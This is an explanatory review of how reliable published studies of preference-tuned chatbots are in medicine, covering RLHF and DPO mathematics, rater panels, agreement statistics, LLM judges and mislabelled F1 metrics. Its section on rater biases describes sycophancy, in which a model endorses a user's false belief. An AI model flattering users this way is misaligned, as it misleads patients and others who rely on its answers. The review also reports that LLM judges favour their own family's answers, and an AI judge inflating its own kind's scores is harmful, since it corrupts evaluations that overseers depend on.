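# How reliable are published studies of preference-tuned language models in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields?

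## What preference tuning is and what kinds of study support its use

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and preference tuning is one of the steps that turn it into a chatbot like ChatGPT. Since 2022, researchers have published thousands of studies of how these chatbots perform in high-stakes work, most of them in medicine, and the studies often suggest that a model is ready for use. Whether a hospital or a court can rely on that suggestion depends on how the researchers chose their test cases and raters, what they measured, and how accurately they reported it.

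### From base model to chatbot

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through preference tuning and other later training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models named the right president, but the later training changed the form of the answer. Lambert says preference tuning mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in ability.

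The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in).

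Developers next collect preferences. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater picks the better one or ranks them all. For InstructGPT, the contractors did this for about 33,000 prompts. Some developers ask for more detail. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced each judgment to a winner and a loser before training, so "slightly clearer" and "far less dangerous" counted the same. The rater can also be another language model, known as an LLM judge. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ranking answers this way costs a tenth as much as using human raters.

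Developers can use the resulting pairs in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

### The mathematics of a preference

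Both methods usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers the first. The reward $r$ is an answer's score, $e$ is the constant of about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% because only the difference counts, so the scale has no point above which an answer is good enough.

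In RLHF, developers fit $r$ so that the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. They then look for the chatbot that makes this quantity largest:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over prompts and over the chatbot's answers to them. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable numbers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it came from. (Readers of the original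 papers should check which way $\beta$ runs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) a larger $\beta$ means a harder push towards high reward, the reverse of the usage here.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the chatbot's own probabilities can do the reward model's job. What remains is the DPO loss, a number that training tries to make small. It is easiest to read with a symbol $s$ for how far training has shifted the probability of an answer:

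$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the winner of a pair, $y_l$ is the loser, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The average is over all the pairs.

Suppose a patient asks about a drug dose, a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the fraction is 1 and $s$ is 0 for both answers. Then $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the model gives A twice its old probability and B half. Now $s$ is 0.693 for A and −0.693 for B. The difference inside $\sigma$ is $0.5 \times 0.693 - 0.5 \times (-0.693) = 0.693$, so $\sigma$ is 0.667 and the loss falls to 0.405. If the model had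 instead halved A's probability and doubled B's, the loss would have risen to 1.099. Rafailov and colleagues show that such wrongly ordered pairs also get the most weight in the next update.

If both answers stated a dangerous dose and A merely stated it more politely, every number in the example would stay the same.

### Why agreement with raters differs from being correct or safe

Both methods optimize agreement with the raters' choices. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often better only relative to the other one, and that sometimes both are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure as a whole fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

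The raters had their own ideas of what makes an answer good. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote an influential paper on RLHF whose developers declined to define "helpful" and "harmless" and "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They also cite an experiment in which answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Lambert lists other biases that models pick up from raters, including a preference for length, certain formatting and flattery. The preference for flattery is one source of sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. A patient who writes that antibiotics cure colds gives such a signal.

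Preference tuning isn't necessarily bad for accuracy. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. Raters can catch these inventions by checking the text, but they can't catch a wrong dose unless they know the right one. InstructGPT still made up facts. Developers can also build correctness into the pairs, for instance by always pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, but most questions in a clinic or law office don't come with an answer that can be checked this way.

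Safety is even harder for raters to judge, because they see an isolated answer on a screen. Much of the harm that concerns Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues arises from the setting in which people use a model: who reads the answer, what they do next, and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

### Two kinds of paper

Some researchers preference-tune a model for their own field and report what changed. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT with DPO. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, describe a project that used DPO to stop a model from inventing comparisons with earlier scans when it drafted radiology reports. A paper like this can compare the model before and after tuning, so it can provide evidence about preference tuning as a method.

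Far more researchers question a finished chatbot and score its replies. These papers belong to the same literature because the chatbots are themselves preference-tuned. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) note this of ChatGPT in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. Lambert lists three kinds of later training in current use: SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A chatbot's score on a medical examination reflects the base model and all of this training, and researchers outside the company can't separate their effects.

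Far more studies use ready-made models than fine-tune them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, found that 278 of the studies they reviewed, over 60%, only prompted a model. Another 92 used SFT on medical text, alone or with images, and the review cites at most a handful that used RLHF or DPO. Of the 95 articles in *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics*, 70 studied GPT-4 or a variant, and 7 involved any fine-tuning. Of the 40 studies in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, 30 used only ready-made models.

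Medicine also supplies most of the evidence about the literature's quality. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Most audits (studies that check other studies) examine papers from this pool. A typical one is *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which covers 246 radiology papers, 109 of which test how well a model handles radiological cases. Conclusions about law and other fields rest largely on analogy with medicine.

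### From test cases to a deployment claim

In a typical study, a hospital team might collect 100 messages from patients, have a chatbot answer each one, and ask three physicians to score the answers from 1 to 5. If the chatbot's average score is higher than the average for replies written by staff, the team might conclude that the chatbot could take over some of the correspondence. That conclusion is a deployment claim, a statement that a model is fit for real use or that using it would help. It depends on the test cases, outputs, ratings, metric and comparison, and it can be no stronger than the weakest of them.

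The test cases sometimes represent the real work poorly. Zhou and colleagues found diagnostic studies that used clinical notes written by a language model or snippets from college books. A high score may also reflect memorization if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, a problem called test contamination.

A model's outputs depend on its version, its settings and the exact wording of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues cite a case in which asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" cut accuracy on cholecystitis (gallbladder inflammation) by 10.6%.

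Ratings can come from people, from an LLM judge or from a program that compares each output with an answer key. In the same review, 266 studies used automated scoring, 112 used human raters and 20 used an LLM judge. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters gave the same judgment. Researchers report it as a raw percentage or correct it for chance, most often with Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Human ratings of preference-tuned models involve a circularity, because developers trained the models to please raters and the study then measures how much raters like the output. Physicians are better placed than crowdworkers to spot a medical error, but a long, warm, well-formatted reply can still sway their ratings.

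*Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes several metrics for condensing ratings into a number. If raters answer yes or no, one small slip can fail a whole answer, whereas on a graded scale it lowers the score by a point. Raters may also count errors, or edit the text until it is acceptable and use the amount of editing as the score. For tasks with right and wrong labels, many papers give an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive findings that are true) and recall (the share of true cases that it found). F1 has several versions, which can differ widely on the same data. Averages should come with a measure of spread or of uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. The standard deviation describes how far individual values lie from their average, while the standard error describes how uncertain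 the average is and shrinks as the sample grows.

Researchers need a baseline to compare the tuned model with. It might be the untuned model, the same model with a better prompt, or a human professional, and the choice determines what the study can show. A study that finds the tuned model outperforms hospital staff, for example, doesn't show whether tuning helped.

The last step, from the average score to the claim, is the largest. An average of 4.2 out of 5 could come from 100 decent replies, or from 80 excellent ones and 20 that might hurt someone. To support the claim, the team would have to show how the score relates to the intended job, which Gallifant and colleagues ask authors to report, and say who checks the replies before patients read them.

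### Four faults that readers confuse

Incomplete reporting means that the paper leaves out something a reader needs, such as the version of the chatbot, though the study may have been sound. Biased design means that the study was designed in a way that favoured one result. If the physicians in the example knew which replies came from the chatbot, the comparison is suspect even if the paper describes the arrangement in full, and a second team that copied the design would copy the bias. Honest error is an accidental mistake in work that someone really did, such as typing 4.2 as 2.4 or labelling a standard error as a standard deviation. Fabrication is inventing data or results, such as ratings that no physician gave.

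The same anomaly in a paper can have more than one of these causes. An average that no set of whole-number ratings could produce may come from a typing mistake, ratings that the team dropped without saying so, or invented data. Arithmetic can prove that the number is wrong, but finding out why usually requires the raw data. Similarly, a fabricated reference is a citation to a publication that does not exist, whatever the author intended. The author may have pasted it from a chatbot without looking it up, which is careless but different from inventing patients.

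Reporting guidelines, checklists of what a paper must include so that others can judge and repeat the study, directly address only the first fault. An adherence audit counts how many papers report each item on such a checklist. A paper can report every item and still describe a badly biased study, and omitting even half of the items is not evidence of misconduct.

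## How the people or models that rate outputs are chosen and reported

Studies of preference-tuned language models depend on two groups of raters. One group supplies the preferences that developers train on, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, and its mistakes end up in the model. The other group scores the finished model's answers, and those scores, including any mistakes, become the published results. A hospital team that tests a commercial chatbot can choose only the second group.

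### Checking the raters who supply training preferences

Preference labels can't be checked against right answers, as labels on photographs of cats and dogs can, because two careful people can prefer different replies. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a paid annotator who reads some pairs properly and picks at random on the rest. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. An annotator who reads 60% of pairs properly picks A with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. If the annotator picks B, the developer can't tell whether the label reflects a minority preference or a random choice. The paper cites reports of noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

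Companies commonly check annotators by having an expert label some of the same pairs and counting the matches, but this penalizes careful annotators whose tastes differ from the expert's. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether an annotator's own answers are consistent with each other. Annotators who pick at random will do badly on this check whatever their tastes, but those who always pick the longer answer will pass.

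Another method is to hide "golden questions" among the ordinary ones. These are pairs of outputs that have an obvious winner but look like the rest of the work. To find them, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, chose the pairs whose winner a reward model predicted most confidently. On most of the six datasets they examined, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human label over 90% of the time. When they tried the method on 90 paid annotators, those who got every golden question right were also more accurate on the other questions. The gap between good and poor annotators was wider than with open attention checks such as "Please select the first option", which annotators can easily spot.

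Golden questions, which have an obvious better answer, help detect inattentive raters but are a poor test of expertise. If one of two answers gives a slightly wrong drug dose, the better answer isn't obvious, so the pair would probably never be used as a golden question.

### A rating protocol, step by step

Researchers who evaluate a finished model have to decide who will rate it, how many raters to use, what scale and instructions to give them, whether to tell them where each answer came from, and what to do when they disagree. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) document most of these choices in detail in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German medical questions taken from medical students' flashcards. Each question is a sentence with one gap to fill and comes with answers from five language models.

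In one study, all ten physicians who rated the answers were co-authors of the paper. Clinicians are the usual raters in medicine. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged how reliable a model's answers were. They classed 26 as clinical and 45 as public health, which includes advice to patients. In 51 of the 71, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Nine studies, all in public health, mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients or students. Clinicians are well placed to judge accuracy, but in some of the studies they also judged whether an answer was empathetic or easy for a layperson to understand, which patients would have judged better.

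All ten MedQADE physicians rated a core of 200 questions, and two of them rated each of the other 3,600. Most panels are smaller than ten. Among the 68 studies whose panels Yang and colleagues could classify, 22 had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. A study with one rater can't measure agreement between raters. An older review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), covered 142 studies and found the smallest panels in clinical decision support, one of the riskiest uses, where a model advises on diagnosis or treatment. The medians there were 2 raters and 22 outputs. The review suggests that qualified raters for this work are harder to find and cost more.

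The MedQADE physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Written guidelines dealt with borderline cases in advance. For example, if the question asked for the blood group of a universal donor, "O negative" counted as correct but "O" alone did not, because it was too vague. Without that rule, physicians who agreed on the medicine might still have marked "O" differently.

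Other studies give raters more discretion. In the review by Yang and colleagues, 24 of the 71 studies used a five-point scale, and others used anything from 3 to 12 points. Another 23 relied on a rubric the researchers had written themselves, and only two used a validated questionnaire on its own. Five studies didn't define the qualities they were rating. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. Some researchers reported that their raters had trouble distinguishing neighbouring points on the scale. Average scores therefore can't be compared across studies.

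Of the 71 studies, 45 assessed factual correctness, but only 12 assessed whether an answer could cause harm, and only 2 of those 12 were clinical. A study that assesses only correctness provides weak evidence about safety, because a small factual error can be more dangerous than a large one.

Blinding means hiding the source of an answer from the rater, and it matters most when a study compares a chatbot with human professionals. Tam and colleagues found that 41 of the 142 studies they reviewed described blinded ratings, 20 described unblinded ones, and the rest gave no explicit information. Blinding can fail, since a long reply with headings and a warm closing line may reveal that a chatbot wrote it.

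The last step is to settle disagreements. MedQADE used the majority label. Where a question's two raters had not produced a majority on every answer, the tenth physician rated it independently, and that vote counted too. This resolved 2,537 of the 2,770 answers without a majority. In the end, 374 of the 19,000 answers (2%) had no majority, and the team left them out when it calculated accuracy. That is a small share, but answers that divide physicians are probably among the hardest to use safely, and dropping them makes the remaining answers look more clear-cut than those a clinic would see. Other studies average the ratings, which hides disagreement altogether, because a 5 and a 1 give the same average as two 3s.

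### How much of the protocol papers report

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how often authors describe these steps. They hand-coded 284 papers from the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025 against 20 criteria. In each paper, people had judged longer pieces of model-written text. The median paper reported 7 criteria, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but the researchers expected most papers to report 15 or 16. They also coded leniently, giving a paper credit for any information on a criterion, however thin.

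| What the paper reported | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| The qualities rated, such as accuracy or fluency | 98% |
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any information about the raters' background | 71% |
| Instructions given to the raters | 52% |
| How disagreements were settled | 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings, such as training | 22% |

Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported inter-rater agreement. These made up 46% of all papers. Only 9% gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for the human ratings. None used a power analysis, which calculates before a study how many outputs it needs to detect a difference of a given size. The number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170.

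A model's pass rate is less certain when fewer outputs are rated. If 136 of a model's 170 outputs pass, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 73% to 85%, so a rival that scores 76% may be just as good. In the older studies of clinical decision support, which typically rated 22 outputs, 18 passes would give an interval of about 61% to 93%. Readers can't judge this uncertainty from the percentage alone.

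These papers come from computer science rather than medical journals, so the percentages may not hold for clinical research, where authors can use TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline with items on raters. The 20 criteria also did not include blinding, so the audit can't show whether authors have become more open about it since the 2024 review. The audit does show that many authors leave out details that a second team would need to repeat the ratings.

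### What an agreement figure means

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of outputs to which the two raters gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

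Suppose two physicians each judge the same 200 outputs as safe or unsafe. Each passes 95% of them, and they agree on 91%. If each had handed out labels at random at the same rates, both would have passed an output 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would have failed it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.05$$

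The two physicians agreed on 91% of the outputs, mainly because nearly all the outputs were safe, but kappa is close to zero. Each physician failed 10 outputs, but they had only one of those failures in common. They hardly agreed on which outputs were dangerous, which is what the study needed to establish.

If each physician had passed half of the outputs instead, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 91% would have given a kappa of 0.82. Kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split as well as on how often the raters agree. In MedQADE, for example, physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 versus 0.656). The small model was right so rarely (13.6% of the time) that physicians could agree often just by marking its answers wrong.

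Authors should report both the raw percentage agreement between raters and kappa, ideally with the counts. Philipp and colleagues report both, along with two other measures. Tam and colleagues found Cohen's kappa in only 5 of their 142 studies. Authors who report it often describe the value with a word such as "moderate", which by convention covers 0.41 to 0.60. The word comes from a general-purpose scale and doesn't show whether the ratings are good enough for a particular decision.

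Mei and colleagues measured their own coders' agreement on five papers, but their paper gives two different sets of figures. In the methods section, the coders agreed on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, and had a kappa of 0.46 to 0.52 on multiple-choice questions. In a later sample passage, meant to show others how to report such a study, the figures are 73% and 0.54 for yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 for multiple choice. Two raters who agree on 73% of yes-or-no questions can't have a kappa above about 0.50, so the 0.54 must be either an average over quite unequal pairs or questions, or a mistake. The discrepancy hardly threatens the main result, since coding errors of this size would not turn a median of 7 into 15, but individual percentages in the audit could be off by several points.

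### When experts really disagree

Agreement can be low even when raters do their job well. If 70% of qualified physicians would accept an answer and 30% would reject it, two careful physicians picked at random will agree on it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Mei and colleagues warn that agreement figures mix this kind of disagreement with the kind caused by unclear instructions. Physicians also disagree about diagnoses. In one study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, pathologists who read breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time on a borderline type of abnormality.

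HealthBench is a large collection of health conversations with model answers, which physicians judged against criteria such as whether the answer asked for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Better selection of raters would not have reduced this disagreement much. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria for only 15.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

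The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case. Some of that must be honest difference of opinion about an answer, and some may be slips or tiredness. We can't tell the two apart from the data because each physician judged a case only once.

One test in the paper helps to explain the disagreement. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in conversations with missing information or ambiguous wording as in those with no uncertainty, but no higher where the medicine itself was uncertain. This is evidence against blaming low agreement on the difficulty of medicine. It also suggests that giving raters more of the patient's history would be an easy way to improve agreement, though the effect explained only about 3% of the variance.

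Real disagreement among raters is a reason to report the ratings in more detail. Under majority vote, an answer counts as correct whether six of ten physicians accept it or all ten do. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot write to patients would want to know how many answers are of each kind.

### Language models as judges

Physician ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges. Mei and colleagues coded 284 papers and found that about half used an LLM judge. In 20% of the papers that used one, the judge scored qualities that no human rater had checked.

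To validate an LLM judge, researchers have it rate answers that experts have also rated, then compare the labels. A poorly chosen comparison can make the judge look better than it is. In MedQADE, pairs of physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.612, and GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the physicians' majority label at 0.616. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority label is steadier than any one person's opinion and agreement with it tends to be higher. Philipp and colleagues therefore also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. By that measure physicians scored 0.709, well above GPT-5.4 Mini. The nine LLM judges ranged from 0.327 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.694 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so a claim that "LLM judges agree with experts" is incomplete unless it names the judge.

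The best model judge came close to a physician, but the answers were relatively easy to grade because most were a word or a short phrase and the judge had a reference answer. A reply to a worried patient is much harder to grade. Stronger judges might do better, since the team chose fairly cheap models and the lowest reasoning settings available.

The judges also differed from the physicians in how often they abstained, which kappa doesn't capture. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, from a median of 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini could also abstain but never did in 19,000 ratings each, so a team relying on abstentions to identify doubtful cases for human review would have received none from either model.

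Judges also tend to favour answers like their own. In MedQADE, five models both answered questions and judged answers. Four of them marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often, by 4.4 points. Because all the judges rated the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain these gaps. General leniency could explain part of them, though, because the comparison doesn't adjust for judges that rate every model's answers generously.

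In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two answers, so general leniency made no difference. They used two sizes of model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and collected 9,312 judgments. No judge was given its own answers, only those of the other model in its family.

A Qwen judge may vote for Qwen more often than for the other families because it is biased or because Qwen's answers are better. By those votes alone, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the worst. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the same confusion of bias with quality in earlier work, and addresses it by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of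 the vote from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore had an advantage of 7.6 points with their own judge. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

The judge models seem to favour answers from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) in a text, and the judges assigned about twice the probability per piece to answers from their own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured favouritism by 61%, though this is a correlation and doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favouritism.

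Models vary widely in how they rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared several large models on one set of difficult questions and found that, relative to other judges, they ranged from under-rating their own answers by 38% to over-rating them by 90%. A correction that works for one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

Judges can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues showed the same two answers in reverse order, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random guessing would change the winner about half the time, so a higher rate means the judge was choosing by position. The study used open models from 2024 and general questions, and newer judges may be more consistent. Studies should still show each pair in both orders and report how often the winner changes.

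### When the same model teaches and grades

The most serious case arises when the judge model, or one closely related to it, also helped train the model being tested. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "preference leakage" in their paper of the same name. It can occur when the judge and the model used in training are the same, when one was trained from the other or on its outputs, or when both belong to the same model family. The tested model picks up the training model's style along with its knowledge, and a judge with similar preferences gives that style higher scores.

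To measure how much judges favor models trained on their own answers, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then compared the students in pairs, with the three "teacher" models as judges. A pair's score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the pair's two teachers, averaged over both students. For example, if each student won 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be 20%, because 60 is 20% more than the average of 50.

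The scores averaged 23.6% for one student model and 27.9% for the other when GPT-4o and Gemini were the teachers, and 16.4% and 21.9% when Llama and Gemini were. They were close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but not universal. It grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher.

The main experiment used SFT, but a similar problem can arise with preference tuning. If a model picks the preferred output in every training pair, DPO trains the student to match that model's preferences. If the same model then grades the student, a higher score after tuning might reflect better medical answers or only a closer match to the judge's preferences. This question arises for any study with an LLM judge, including the clinical comparison of SFT and DPO by Savage and colleagues, which used GPT-4 as a judge.

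Philipp and colleagues recommend choosing judge models from a different family than the models under test, naming them, and checking their ratings against physicians' independent labels. The physicians' labels matter most, because a judge from another family may have the same bias toward long, confident answers.

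## When a metric's name does not match what was measured

Researchers condense ratings into a score, and the score's name can mislead readers in three ways. They may use the wrong name, for instance by printing micro F1 scores in a column headed "macro F1". They may use a name that several formulas share without saying which formula they used. Or they may calculate and label a score correctly but present it as a measure of something broader, such as treating a medical examination mark as a measure of clinical reasoning. Researchers can fix a wrong name with a correction and an ambiguous one by printing the formula, but they need new evidence to support an overly broad claim.

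### One set of predictions, several F1 scores

Suppose a clinic receives 100 messages from patients, and 10 of them are urgent. A model flags 10 messages as urgent, but only 5 of them are. It misses the other 5 urgent messages and correctly leaves 85 routine ones unflagged. Its accuracy, the share of messages it labelled correctly, is 90%. A model that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy.

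The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For urgent messages, precision and recall are both 5/10, so F1 is 0.50. For routine messages, both are 85/90, so F1 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.72. Micro F1 pools the counts from both classes before applying the formula. Every wrong label is a false alarm for one class and a miss for the other, so pooled precision and recall are both 90/100, and micro F1 is 0.90. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that micro F1 always equals accuracy in this kind of task. Some studies instead report weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by the size of the class and is also 0.90 here.

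"F1" alone could refer to 0.50, 0.72 or 0.90. A reader who took 0.90 to be the score for urgent messages would expect the model to miss about one in ten of them, but it misses half.

Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately across the classes, then combines the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank models differently. Both formulas give 0.72 for the clinic's model, but they give different scores for model B, which is more cautious and flags only two messages, both urgent.

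| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages found | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy, or micro F1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 for urgent messages | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Macro F1 (average of the F1 scores) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Macro F1 (F1 of the averages) | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Model B misses eight of the ten urgent messages, yet it ranks first on accuracy and on one of the two macro F1 scores. A paper could therefore recommend it while reporting only correct numbers.

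Authors often leave readers to guess how a metric was calculated or why it was chosen. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent competitions in which teams built systems to classify text. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for the metric, and 73.8% either gave no reason for choosing it or gave a stock one such as "as is standard". One team trained its system for one version of macro F1 because it didn't know that the organizers were using another. The choice of metric also affects who wins. In a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organizers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, the average of the recall for each class. The system in fifth place was more accurate than either of the joint winners. Its recall also varied less between classes, from 64% to 70%, while one winner's ranged from 51% to 88%.

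Studies can fix this by printing the confusion matrix, a table that shows how many items of each true class received each label. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends this because different mistakes can have different consequences. Its example has three classes and a micro F1 of 80.0%, which does not show that the model found only half of the smallest class. For the clinic, the matrix has only four numbers (5, 5, 5 and 85), from which a reader can calculate every score in the table and work out how far to trust a flag in a clinic where urgent messages are rarer.

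### Wrong labels and wrong arithmetic

Even literature reviews sometimes mislabel metrics. *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (2021) covers programs that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. In a preprint of the review, a table legend defines the symbol for macro F1 as "Micro-averaged F1-score". It also describes the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a program ranks true cases above false ones, as a kind of F1 score. Both are probably typing errors. An attentive reader can spot the first because the legend already has a symbol for micro F1, but someone copying a column into another review might not notice.

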